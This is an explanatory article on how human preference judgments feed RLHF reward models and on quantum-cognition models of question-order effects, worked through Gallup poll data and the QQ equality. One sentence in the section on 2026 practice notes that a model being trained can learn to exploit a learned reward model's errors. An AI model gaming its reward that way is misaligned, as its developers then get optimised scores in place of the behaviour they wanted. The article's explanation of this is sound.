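# Order effects and non-classical probability in human preference judgments for AI training

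## How human judgments become a training signal

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on human judgments. A person, called a rater, reads two or more of a language model's answers to the same request and marks the best one. Later training pushes the model towards answers like those the raters chose. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

RLHF treats a rater's choice as a measurement of a preference the rater already holds. Surveys and psychology experiments have long given reasons to doubt this. People's answers shift with the wording of a question, the other options offered, and the order in which questions are asked (an order effect). Some of these shifts break rules of classical probability, and others break rules of choice theory. Since the 1990s, some psychologists and physicists have modelled such patterns with the probability rules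 of quantum theory, an approach called quantum cognition.

Nobody seems yet to have fitted a quantum model to real judgments of AI outputs. Most of the evidence comes from opinion polls and laboratory experiments, so its relevance to people who rate chatbots for AI training is largely inferred.

### From one comparison to a trained model

A well-documented early case is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI described in 2022. The company hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that each rater saw a request with four to nine candidate answers and ranked the answers from best to worst.

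Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows an early rating screen from the AI company Anthropic, on which the rater converses with the model and then chooses between two replies on an eight-point scale. The even number of points rules out a tie. Training used only which reply the rater preferred, not how strongly. Some public sites allow ties, and many products collect only a thumbs up or down. Lambert calls the design of these screens "more of an art than a science", because few people have studied how small changes affect the answers.

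When a rater ranks answer A above answer B, that judgment joins a dataset. For InstructGPT, the dataset held rankings of answers to about 33,000 requests, and a single ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. OpenAI then trained a reward model on the pairs. The reward model is a second language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a request and an answer and returns a single score. Training adjusts the model until it usually gives the higher score to the answer the rater preferred.

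In the last stage, the language model answers some 31,000 further requests that carry no human labels. The reward model, rather than a rater, scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. Ouyang and colleagues caution that the model has learned the *stated* preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and researchers.

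### The Bradley-Terry formula

To get from verdicts to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the formula gives 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, because the result depends only on the difference.

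Training uses the formula to infer scores from raters' choices. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the rater's actual choice. With a score difference of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the total loss is lowest when the difference is about 1. Greater disagreement among raters therefore produces a smaller difference between the two scores.

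Few pairs get 100 verdicts, though. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that a typical answer in this kind of data enters only one comparison. The reward model has to estimate that answer's score from verdicts on similar answers.

### Where human comparisons stand in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check whether the answer is right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, recommends such checks wherever a task allows them, because they cost almost nothing to run and always give the same answer the same score. A learned reward model is only an approximation, with errors that the model being trained can learn to exploit. Programs mostly cannot check open-ended helpfulness. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*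 (2026) describes one alternative, a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. An AI judge applies the criteria one at a time, and a formula combines the results. According to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), training on program-checked or rubric-graded rewards has become a standard stage.

People still provide preference judgments for AI training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks that crowd workers do to improve its models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA relied mainly on RLHF for the models' chat abilities and added newly collected preference data.

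The reward model in that case was generative: a language model that writes out its assessment. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several findings that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones. But NVIDIA trained its judge for that earlier model to match recorded preference rankings and helpfulness scores, many of them from people, so a developer can stop using the Bradley-Terry formula and still depend on recorded judgments.

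Developers also reuse old human judgments. In the *Rufus-Air* (2026) recipe, "RLHF" means training against an existing open reward model with no new human labels, so any quirks in that reward model's data carry over. Outsiders can't easily tell how much human judgment goes into the leading models. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes most providers as heavily dependent on RLHF but not very open about the process, and Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

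### What the pipeline assumes about a rater

Sun and colleagues spell out a set of assumptions from which the Bradley-Terry formula follows:

- Every answer to a given request has a fixed utility, a number for how good it is.
- A rater adds a personal bias to each answer's utility and picks the answer with the higher total.
- The difference between the two biases is a fresh random draw for each comparison, from a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution.

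In plain terms, the assumption is that a stable preference exists, the task measures it, and any remaining variation is random. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe much the same idea as a label drawn at random from a population with a true preference probability. They note that the field has often relied on this idea without noticing. They also describe a more realistic rater, who sometimes stops paying attention and in effect chooses at random.

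InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The reasons for their disagreements matter a great deal for training, but this figure alone doesn't distinguish differences of taste from carelessness or the effects of how the responses were displayed.

For example, suppose A's true lead over B is 1 point, so that attentive raters choose A 73% of the time, but one verdict in five is a coin flip. A then wins about 68.5% of comparisons, and the fitted lead shrinks to 0.78 points. The estimate is less precise, but A still ranks ahead of B, and more data will confirm that order.

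Suppose a habit replaces the coin flips, so that raters favour whichever answer they read first as if it had an extra half point, and A always appears first. A wins 82% of the time and the fitted lead is 1.5 points. A million more comparisons would give the same estimate with greater confidence. A would still win more than half of the comparisons if it were actually 0.3 points worse than B. This kind of variation is systematic, so collecting more of the same data does not remove it. Showing B first to half of the raters would nearly cancel the effect of this habit, but a developer has to suspect the habit before designing around it.

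In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course, Lambert goes further and doubts that raters have a stable preference to measure. A 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern guarantees that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences meet a few conditions. Lambert thinks essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift while people label, depend on framing, and reduce many qualities to one number. This is an expert's reading of the literature rather than a measurement on raters.

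### The rules that answers can break

Three of the rules at issue come from probability theory. Suppose raters answer two yes/no questions about the same text: is it accurate, and is it polite?

- **Order is irrelevant to a joint probability.** "Accurate and polite" is the same event as "polite and accurate". If 50% of raters say yes to both when accuracy comes first and 40% when politeness comes first, the two figures cannot both be the probability of that one event.
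- **A conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts.** Every text that is accurate and polite is accurate. Many people nonetheless rank a conjunction above one of its parts, most famously in the Linda problem, a question about a fictional woman's job and politics.
- **The law of total probability.** The overall chance of something is a weighted average of its chances in each possible case, so it must lie between the lowest and the highest of them.

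A 1992 experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky appears to break the third rule. Participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect and the payoffs depend on both choices. *Quantum Cognition* (Pothos and Busemeyer, 2022) reports that 3% cooperated after learning that the opponent had defected, and 16% after learning that the opponent had cooperated. When participants didn't know the opponent's move, 37% cooperated, which is higher than any weighted average of 3% and 16%.

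The other two rules come from choice theory. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The Bradley-Terry model assumes a stricter version because its score differences add. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the rule that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. If people choose A twice as often as B, they should still do so after C is added, however many people choose C. Decoys, which are options added to make a similar option look better, can change those odds.

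InstructGPT's use of ranking data depends on this rule. A rater who put A above B may have been comparing them alongside seven other answers, but the training loss treats the pair as if A and B had appeared alone. A ranked list also cannot record circular preferences, so any intransitivity among answers shown together is lost before training begins.

Preference data can violate a choice rule and still obey classical probability. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Classical probability can describe this population, but the Bradley-Terry model can't, because its best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

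Classical probability can explain even the apparent breaches of its rules if the analyst treats question order as part of the event. The probability of two yeses when the accuracy question comes first is then separate from the probability of two yeses when the politeness question comes first, and classical theory does not require them to be equal. The Prisoner's Dilemma result can be explained the same way, since knowing the opponent's choice and not knowing it are different conditions. Pothos and Busemeyer, who favour quantum models, agree that such findings do not disprove classical theory. But without further assumptions, this explanation fits any pair of results. It is more useful to compare specific models that predict how answers in one order should relate to answers in the other.

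### What "quantum" means here

Quantum cognition supplies models of that specific sort. Physicists developed new probability rules along with quantum mechanics, and psychologists have borrowed the rules "without any of the physics", in Pothos and Busemeyer's phrase. The models don't rely on any assumption about how neurons work or on the much-disputed idea that the brain is a quantum device. Economists similarly borrow mathematics from physics when they price stock options with an equation closely related to the one for heat flow.

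Quantum cognition holds that some pairs of questions are incompatible, meaning that answering one changes the state of mind in which a person answers the other, so the results depend on the order. The standard version, the projective model, represents that state as a vector that each answer projects onto a new direction. When questions are compatible, the quantum rules give the same results as the classical ones.

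Non-classical probability appeals to Pothos and Busemeyer because one set of principles covers order effects, the Linda problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma result, which psychologists had tended to explain separately. It draws on an older idea in psychology that people often construct a judgment while giving it. If that holds for raters of AI outputs, a comparison partly creates the preference that the reward model then learns.

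## The quantum model of answers given in sequence

Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, set out the projective model for the simple case in which a person answers two yes/no questions, one right after the other. Their worked example uses two questions from a 1997 Gallup poll, whether Bill Clinton is honest and trustworthy and whether Al Gore is. They chose the numbers to keep the geometry simple, not to match the poll.

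### Four rules

The model rests on four rules.

1. **Beliefs are a vector of length 1.** The vector lives in a space whose dimensions stand for combinations of features that the person may or may not attribute to the thing in question.
2. **Each possible answer is a subspace.** A subspace is a line through the origin, a plane, or the equivalent in more dimensions. "Yes" and "no" to the same question lie at right angles, because each answer excludes the other.
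3. **The probability of an answer is the squared length of the belief vector's projection onto that answer's subspace.** A projection is the shadow the vector casts when the light shines straight down onto the subspace.
4. **Giving an answer changes the beliefs.** The projection, stretched back to length 1, becomes the new belief vector.

The squaring in rule 3 makes the probabilities add up to 1. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths of the shadows on two perpendicular axes sum to the squared length of the vector, which is 1. Wang and Busemeyer compare the operation to a regression, in which a question "fits" the person's beliefs as closely as possible and the shadow's squared length is the share of those beliefs that the answer accounts for.

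Rule 4 contains the model's main psychological claim, that answering a question changes the belief. The answer replaces the old belief vector with a new one, and the next question acts on the new vector. In the classical picture, answering a question reports a belief without changing it.

### Clinton and Gore in two dimensions

Each answer is represented by a single line, which Wang and Busemeyer call a ray. The "yes to Clinton" ray lies along the horizontal axis and the "no to Clinton" ray along the vertical one. The "yes to Gore" ray runs at 45 degrees, halfway between them, and the "no to Gore" ray is perpendicular to it. The initial belief vector is (.8367, .5477), which is about 33 degrees from "yes to Clinton" and 12 degrees from "yes to Gore".

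If the interviewer asks about Clinton first, the projection onto the "yes" ray is the horizontal coordinate, .8367. Its square is .70, so 70% of people in this state of mind call Clinton honest. If the interviewer asks about Gore first, the projection of the same vector onto the "yes to Gore" ray has length .9789, and its square is .96, the probability of a "yes".

Now take the second question. Someone who has just said yes to Clinton has a belief vector lying exactly on the "yes to Clinton" ray. From there "yes to Gore" is 45 degrees away, so the projection has length .7071 and the probability is .50. Someone who said no to Clinton now sits on the vertical axis, also 45 degrees from "yes to Gore", and again the probability is .50. Gore's overall rate in second position is therefore

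.70 × .50 + .30 × .50 = .50

and, by the same steps, Clinton's rate after the Gore question is

.96 × .50 + .04 × .50 = .50

A gap of 26 points between the two politicians has vanished because each question came second instead of first. The full set of answer pairs looks like this:

| Answers | Clinton asked first | Gore asked first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes to both | 35% | 48% |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 35% | 2% |
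| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 15% | 48% |
| No to both | 15% | 2% |

This example is only a crude model of real respondents. In it, both rates fall when their question comes second, but in the actual poll Clinton's rate rose. The second answer in the example is also equally likely to be yes or no whatever the first one was, while about nine in ten of the poll's respondents who called Clinton honest then said the same of Gore. A serious model of the poll follows the same four rules but needs more dimensions, with planes or larger subspaces in place of rays.

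### Incompatible questions

The order effect in the example arises because the two questions use different axes. Projecting onto "yes to Clinton" sets the second coordinate to zero, while projecting onto "yes to Gore" replaces both coordinates with their average.

Deleting the second coordinate of (.8367, .5477) gives (.8367, 0), and averaging the coordinates then gives (.418, .418), whose squared length is .35. Averaging first gives (.692, .692), and deleting the second coordinate then gives (.692, 0), whose squared length is .48. These squared lengths are the two "yes to both" figures in the table.

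Suppose P is the projection onto "yes" to one question, R is the projection onto "yes" to the other, and S is the belief vector. The product RP means "apply P, then R". The chance of two yeses is the squared length of RPS when the first question is asked first, and of PRS when the order is reversed. If RP = PR, the projections commute and the questions are called compatible. The chance of two yeses is then the same in both orders, as are the chances of the other three answer pairs. Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, prove the converse: if the projections do not commute, at least one belief vector shows an order effect. Other belief vectors may show none, so finding no order effect in one group of people doesn't establish that two questions are compatible.

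In *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology*, Wang and Busemeyer (2015) explain that a compatible model of the Clinton and Gore questions needs at least four dimensions, one for each combination of answers. The squares of the belief vector's four coordinates form an ordinary joint probability distribution, and a person can be certain about both politicians at once. This is impossible in the two-dimensional model, where a belief vector lying on "yes to Clinton" is 45 degrees from both Gore rays, so a person who is certain about one politician is completely uncertain about the other.

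Wang and Busemeyer suggest that the four-dimensional version takes more mental effort, and that people build it only for combinations they have met often. If so, order effects should be strongest for unfamiliar pairs of questions. They cite field experiments from the 1988 and 1992 US presidential elections, in which order effects on opinions about issues shrank as election day approached. This fits their suggestion, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that people's opinions become firmer during a campaign. Wang and Busemeyer say that one can only speculate at this stage about which questions are compatible.

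In easy cases, modellers can judge by intuition whether two questions are compatible. Pothos and Busemeyer treat "Is Linda a feminist?" and "Does Linda have black hair?" as compatible because answering one is unlikely to change how anyone sees the other. No comparable rule of thumb exists for the questions raters answer about AI outputs, such as whether a reply is accurate and whether it is polite. If a modeller calls two questions incompatible only after seeing an order effect, the model has described the effect, not predicted it. The model therefore needs a prediction that does not depend on the modeller deciding which questions are compatible.

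### The QQ equality

In the table above, the two answers differ 50% of the time whichever question comes first. The total is 35% + 15% with Clinton first and 2% + 48% with Gore first, so it stays the same even though individual entries change by as much as 33 points.

Wang and Busemeyer proved that this is no accident of the chosen numbers. It holds for every belief vector, every pair of yes/no questions and any number of dimensions. They call it the QQ equality, for "quantum question". Written out, with each pair of answers in the order given:

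P(A yes, B no) + P(A no, B yes) = P(B yes, A no) + P(B no, A yes)

The difference between the left side and the right side is called q, and the model says that q is zero.

The proof takes a few lines of algebra and needs two facts about projections. Projecting twice onto the same subspace is the same as projecting once, so PP = P. And the squared length of a vector such as RPS equals the expected value of the matrix PRP, meaning the number S·(PRP)S. The projection for "no" is 1 − P, where 1 is the operation that leaves every vector alone. With question A (projection P) first and question B (projection R) second, the matrices for the two ways of giving different answers are:

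- yes to A, then no to B: P(1 − R)P = P − PRP
- no to A, then yes to B: (1 − P)R(1 − P) = R − PR − RP + PRP

The PRP terms cancel when the two lines are added, which leaves

P + R − PR − RP

Swapping P and R leaves this expression unchanged. Its expected value is the chance that the answers differ, so that chance is the same in both orders. Tull and Ozawa give essentially this proof for the chance that the answers agree, which is 1 minus the chance that they differ.

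In the Clinton and Gore example, the expression equals half the identity matrix, so the answers differ 50% of the time for every belief vector, not just the one Wang and Busemeyer picked.

The QQ equality allows a wide range of order effects but requires them to balance. If "yes to both" gains 13 points when the order changes, as it does in the table, "no to both" must lose 13. Each order of questions yields four percentages that sum to 100, so three are free to vary, or six for the two orders together. The equality removes one of the six. This restriction is modest, but it has no adjustable quantity, so an analyst can test it by counting answers, without estimating a belief vector or an angle.

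Nothing in ordinary probability theory suggests that q should be zero when order effects are present. The symmetry was known in the mathematics of quantum theory well before anyone applied it to polls. Niestegge (2009), in *Conditional probability, three-slit experiments, and the Jordan algebra structure of quantum mechanics*, credits it to Alfsen and Shultz, who took it as a postulate, and remarks that a physical justification for it is hard to find. In the quantum model the symmetry follows from the geometry, and its psychological justification isn't obvious either.

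Compatible questions satisfy the equality trivially, because their order changes nothing. Tull and Ozawa therefore warn against reading q = 0 as a sign of anything quantum. They describe the equality as a partial *absence* of an order effect, which is informative only when the data also show an order effect. Even then, some classical models make the same prediction.

Models that use only rays must meet a stricter condition. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, notes that in two dimensions the chance of switching from one answer to the other is the same regardless of the first answer and the question order. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) gives an example of data that satisfy the QQ equality but violate this condition. Such data rule out the ray model but not the version with larger subspaces.

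The proof also assumes that only giving the first answer changes the belief vector between the start and the second answer. If the interviewer reads out some background before each question, the background changes the vector too. The sequence of changes then differs between the two orders, and q need not be zero.

This condition matters when testing the equality on raters of AI outputs. It is at least plausible when a rater reads a reply once and then judges whether it is accurate and whether it is polite. If the rater instead reads and grades reply A, then reads and grades reply B, reading B comes between the two judgments. In that case the projective model does not predict a value for q, so a nonzero value would not be evidence against the model.

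### Interference and the similarity index

Asking about Gore first lowers Clinton's rate from 70% to 50% because the belief vector can then reach "yes to Clinton" by two routes, one through "yes to Gore" and one through "no to Gore". The vector's length is .692 after the first route and .145 after the second.

If nobody has asked about Gore, the two lengths are added before squaring, which gives (.692 + .145)² = .837² = .70. If the person has answered the Gore question, only one route was taken, so each length is squared before adding, which gives .479 + .021 = .50. The difference of .20 is the interference term, which is twice the product of the two lengths, the cross term that appears when a sum is squared. It can be positive, negative or zero, and it is always zero for compatible questions.

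The name "interference term" comes from physics. When a particle can pass through either of two slits, the rate at which it hits a given spot is not the sum of the rates with one slit open at a time. In both physics and human judgment, the interference term is the amount by which probabilities depart from the law of total probability, which the Prisoner's Dilemma players in the previous section appeared to break. Pothos and Busemeyer use this term to model the players' choices.

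Wang and Busemeyer rewrite the order effect in terms that a pollster can measure. For question A, the rate in second position minus the rate in first position equals

2 × P(B yes, then A yes) − 2θ × √(P(A yes, asked first) × P(B yes, asked first))

They call θ the similarity index. It is the inner product of the belief vector's projections onto the two "yes" subspaces, after each projection is scaled to length 1, which makes it the cosine of the angle between them. (In complex spaces, θ is only the real part of the inner product.) In the example, θ is the cosine of 45 degrees, .7071, and the formula gives 2 × .479 − 2 × .7071 × .819 = −.20, as expected.

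Like a correlation, θ runs from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that yes to one question is closely aligned with yes to the other in the person's mind. With everything else in the formula fixed, a larger θ lowers the second-position rate. A pollster can solve the formula for θ using either question's order effect. In the real Clinton and Gore poll, the two questions gave estimates of .8397 and .8421.

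The two estimates differ by q divided by a known number, so they match exactly when q is zero, and their agreement adds nothing to the QQ equality. Calling θ a measure of "similarity" is also slightly too strong. With rays in two dimensions, θ depends only on the angle between the questions. In larger spaces it also depends on the belief vector, so two groups of people can have different values of θ for the same pair of questions.

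θ is estimated from the same order effects it is supposed to explain. Wang and Busemeyer propose using three questions, A, B and C, to avoid this circularity. In a two-dimensional model, the angle between A and B and the angle between B and C determine the angle between A and C, apart from whether the two angles add or subtract. Two measured order effects would then predict a third, which would be a much harder test than fitting θ to one pair at a time.

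### One undecided person or a divided crowd

The example assumes that all respondents have the same belief vector, and 70% of them say yes to Clinton. The result would also be 70% if seven in ten people had already settled on "yes to Clinton", with belief vectors lying on that ray, and three in ten had settled on "no". Physicists call the first case a superposition and the second a mixture. We cannot distinguish the two from answers to the Clinton question when it is asked first.

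The Gore question can distinguish the undecided population from the mixture. When it comes first, the undecided population says yes 96% of the time. In the mixture, everyone is 45 degrees from "yes to Gore", so only 50% say yes. The mixture has no interference term to raise the figure, because each person starts on one route or the other.

Rule 4 can also be seen as changing the population. After 100 undecided people are asked about Clinton, about 70 have belief vectors on "yes" and 30 on "no", which is the mixture. Gore's rate in second position is 50% because the first question has turned the undecided population into this mixture.

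The same ambiguity arises with reward models. Suppose 100 raters split 70 to 30 between two AI answers. The Bradley-Terry formula fits a score difference of 0.85 whether 70 raters firmly prefer the first answer and 30 the second, or all 100 are undecided and each has a 70% chance of choosing the first if asked afresh. In the second case, asking a different question first might change the split. The two cases can't be distinguished from the comparison data alone, and nobody has measured which one applies to raters.

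Groups of respondents presumably contain many different belief vectors, and the two questions may be compatible for some people but not for others. The QQ equality still holds for such a group. For each respondent, the chance that the two answers differ is an expected value that is the same in both orders, so its average over respondents is also the same in both orders. Kang states that this requires both orders to draw on the same mix of people. Randomly assigning respondents to the two orders meets this condition, up to sampling error. If one order had more of one kind of person, q could differ from zero even though every respondent fit the model.

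### Quantum instruments

If people are asked whether Clinton is honest, then whether Gore is, then about Clinton again, Rule 4 predicts that half of those who first called Clinton honest will now say he isn't. This is because the Gore question leaves the belief vector on one of the Gore rays, 45 degrees from "yes to Clinton". But most people would presumably remember what they had said a few seconds earlier and repeat it. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues, 2014) pointed out that if people reliably repeat earlier answers after an intervening question, the projections in the projective model must commute, and then there are no order effects.

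Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, responded by using quantum instruments, a wider class of measurements already used in physics. Fuyama, Khrennikov and Ozawa (2025), in *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory*, define an instrument by the probability of each answer given the current state and the new state that follows each answer. In the projective model, a single projection determines both. In a general instrument the two are partly independent, so two instruments can give identical answer probabilities and still leave the person in different states.

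Suppose raters judge whether a reply is accurate and whether it is polite, and 25% of them initially hold each of the four possible combinations of opinions. Any rater who says "accurate" then likes the reply more and will call it polite too. Saying "not accurate", or judging politeness, does not change a rater's opinions.

With accuracy first, the two answers differ only for the 25% who find the reply inaccurate but polite, but they differ for 50% with politeness first, so q is −25 points. The two questions are still compatible in the earlier sense, since a single four-dimensional set of axes works for both. The order effect comes entirely from the change of state after an answer. Classical models can also include such changes, so this particular rule does not require quantum probability.

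Fuyama and colleagues state more generally that non-projective instruments can produce order effects for commuting questions and can satisfy or violate the QQ equality. Lebedev and Khrennikov (2018), in *Quantum-like modeling of the order effect in decision making*, had earlier found violations with unsharp questions, whose answers may be uncertain even when belief is as settled as possible. But in Kang's numerical trials, q stayed at zero in every case where unsharp questions had the same noise on both answers, and violations appeared only in some cases with unequal noise.

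The wider class covers more behaviour but does not make the same sharp prediction. *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (2025) likewise concludes that order effects combined with repeated answers require something more general than projections. If q is clearly different from zero in a poll where only the first answer comes between the two questions, the result refutes only the projective model. A modeller can always switch to an instrument that fits the result, but needs some further reason to prefer it to an equally flexible classical rule.

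## Polls that asked two questions in both orders

To test the QQ equality, researchers need two groups of people who answer the same pair of questions in opposite orders. Pollsters had collected such data for years. Survey organisations normally vary the order between respondents, hoping that order effects cancel out, according to *Quantum theory reveals puzzling pattern in how people respond to some surveys*, an Ohio State University press release reprinted by Innovations Report.

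NORC's *An Alternative Approach to Testing Survey Questions* (2024), a case study from an American survey organisation, describes the design, called a split-ballot experiment. Researchers randomly divide a sample into two halves and give each half a different version of the survey. Because the division is random, the mix of people in each half differs only by chance. If the versions differ only in question order, a gap between the halves' answers that is too large to be chance must come from the order.

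Testing the equality also requires each person's answers to both questions. *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects* criticizes most order experiments for comparing only the overall answers to one question in the two orders and neglecting the links between the questions. Those overall figures are not enough to calculate q.

### Clinton and Gore in the real poll

On 6 and 7 September 1997, Gallup asked about 1,000 Americans the Clinton and Gore questions, half in each order. Clinton got 50% when his question came first and 57% when it followed Gore's. Gore got 68% when his question came first and 60% when it followed Clinton's. Gore's lead was therefore 18 points when comparing the answers to whichever question came first, and 3 points when comparing the answers to whichever came second.

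Those percentages count everyone, including people who gave no yes-or-no answer to one of the questions. Wang and Busemeyer had to drop such people, because q requires a yes or a no to both. That removed 62 people from each half and left these results:

| Answers | Clinton asked first (447 people) | Gore asked first (432 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes to both | 48.99% | 56.25% |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 4.47% | 2.55% |
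| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 17.67% | 19.91% |
| No to both | 28.86% | 21.30% |

In this smaller group, Clinton rises from 53.5% in first position to 58.8% in second, and Gore falls from 76.2% to 66.7%. Gore's change is statistically significant, but Clinton's could be chance.

When Gore came first, "yes to both" was 7.3 percentage points higher and "no to both" was 7.6 points lower, so the changes nearly offset each other. Of the 447 people asked about Clinton first, 99 (22.1%) gave different answers to the two questions, as did 97 of the 432 people (22.5%) asked about Gore first. So q is about −0.3 percentage points, or −.003.

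### How close to zero is close enough?

Even if the equality holds exactly, sampling error will keep q from being exactly zero. Wang and Busemeyer therefore use the standard test for a difference between two proportions, which divides q by its standard error:

√( p(1 − p) × (1/N₁ + 1/N₂) )

Here N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two halves, and p is the share of all respondents whose two answers differ. For Clinton and Gore, p is .223 and the standard error is 2.8 points, so q is about a tenth of a standard error from zero. A poll fails the test of the equality if q is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is 5.5 points in this poll.

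The poll is therefore compatible with any true q between about −6 and +5 points. If the extra 7 points of "yes to both" had come entirely from people with mixed answers, while "no to both" stayed the same, q would have been about 7 points. A poll of this size would probably have detected an imbalance that large, but it could easily have missed a smaller one.

### Four patterns of order effect

Order effects don't always pull two answers together the way they did for Clinton and Gore. *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) traces the terms "consistency" and "contrast" to a 1981 work by Schuman and Presser, and "additive" and "subtractive" to a 2002 article by D. W. Moore. Wang and Busemeyer took one Gallup poll of each type from Moore's article. The percentages below again cover only people who gave a usable answer to both questions.

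| Poll and pattern | "Yes" to one question, asked first → second | "Yes" to the other, asked first → second | q, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinton and Gore (consistency) | 53.5% → 58.8% | 76.2% → 66.7% | −0.3 |
| Gingrich and Dole (contrast) | 47.6% → 40.9% | 68.7% → 71.4% | −0.3 |
| White and black hostility (additive) | 41.6% → 53.9% | 46.1% → 56.0% | −1.9 |
| Rose and Jackson (subtractive) | 66.2% → 53.9% | 48.3% → 35.6% | 15.1 |

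In a contrast effect, the gap between the two widens. In March 1995, Gallup asked whether the Republican politicians Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole were honest and trustworthy. Dole's lead grew from 21 points when each man was asked about first to 31 points when each was asked about second. The answers fit the equality almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence for it. About a fifth of the sample gave no usable pair of answers, and among the rest neither man's shift is statistically significant, though Gingrich's comes close. Question order may therefore have hardly mattered, in which case q would be near zero under almost any theory.

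The poll on racial hostility, from June 1996, is a better test. Gallup asked whether only a few, many, or almost all white people dislike blacks, and asked the same about black people's feelings towards whites. Wang and Busemeyer counted "many" and "almost all" as yes. Both questions got more yes answers when asked second, which is the additive pattern. The share who said yes about whites and no about blacks was 1.7% when the question about whites came first and 13.8% when it came second. The share with the opposite combination fell from 16.1% to 6.0%. These two changes, each more than 10 points, nearly cancelled, as the equality requires.

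Wang and Busemeyer repeated this pair of questions in the laboratory, with 116 people in one order and 108 in the other. The order effects were larger, at 23 and 15 points, and q was 7.6 points. As they report, this does not differ significantly from zero, but with so few people q had to exceed about 12 points to be significant. In a poll the size of the Clinton and Gore one, 7.6 points would have counted as a failure. Their second experiment, on affirmative action for racial minorities and for women, was about as small and produced a consistency effect and a q of 4.3 points, which was also not significant.

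### The Rose and Jackson exception

In July 1999, Gallup asked whether Pete Rose and "Shoeless" Joe Jackson, two baseball players barred from the sport's Hall of Fame, should be eligible for it. Support for each man was over 12 points lower when his question came second. When Rose came first, 34.2% of people gave different answers to the two questions, compared with only 19.0% when Jackson came first. The resulting q of 15.1 points is more than five standard errors from zero.

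"Yes to both" and "no to both" were each 7 to 8 points more common when the Jackson question came first, so the two changes did not offset each other. Wang and Busemeyer also fitted the constrained model to all eight answer frequencies at once. The best fit reproduced the subtractive pattern but missed the actual frequencies by far more than sampling error could explain.

They attribute the failure to the interview script. Many respondents knew little about the players, so the interviewer read out background before each question. Before the Rose question, respondents heard that he was ineligible because of charges that he had gambled on baseball games. Before the Jackson question, they heard about charges that he took gamblers' money to fix the 1919 World Series. Respondents therefore heard new information between their two answers, which violates the condition for the QQ equality.

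Wang and Busemeyer's claim that their model predicted this failure is true only in a limited sense, because the model gives no value for q in such a poll and would have fit −15 points as well as +15.

One objection is that the background can be counted as part of the question, so Gallup simply asked two long questions back to back and the equality should hold. But if background shifts the belief vector and an answer then projects it, the two steps together are generally not a projection, so the proof does not cover them. Modeling such a long question requires one of the more general quantum instruments. This reply keeps the proof consistent with the poll result, but it makes the projective model harder to test, because almost any question gives people some information. Without a rule fixed in advance for what counts as background, a defender of the model could excuse other failures the same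 way.

A new poll could test the explanation by having interviewers read both pieces of background at the start, in the same order for everyone, and then ask the two questions back to back in either order. If Wang and Busemeyer are right, q should drop to about zero.

Missing answers are a smaller worry. Wang and Busemeyer had to leave out 10.6% of the people who heard about Rose first and 6.5% of those who heard about Jackson first, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. Question order can apparently affect who gives a usable pair of answers, which partly undoes the random assignment. But a 4-point difference in exclusions is much too small to explain a q of 15.

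### Seventy national surveys

Three successes and one disputed failure are little evidence on their own. In *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) tested the equality on 70 national surveys, with 651 to 3,006 participants each, and on two laboratory experiments, and reported strong support for it.

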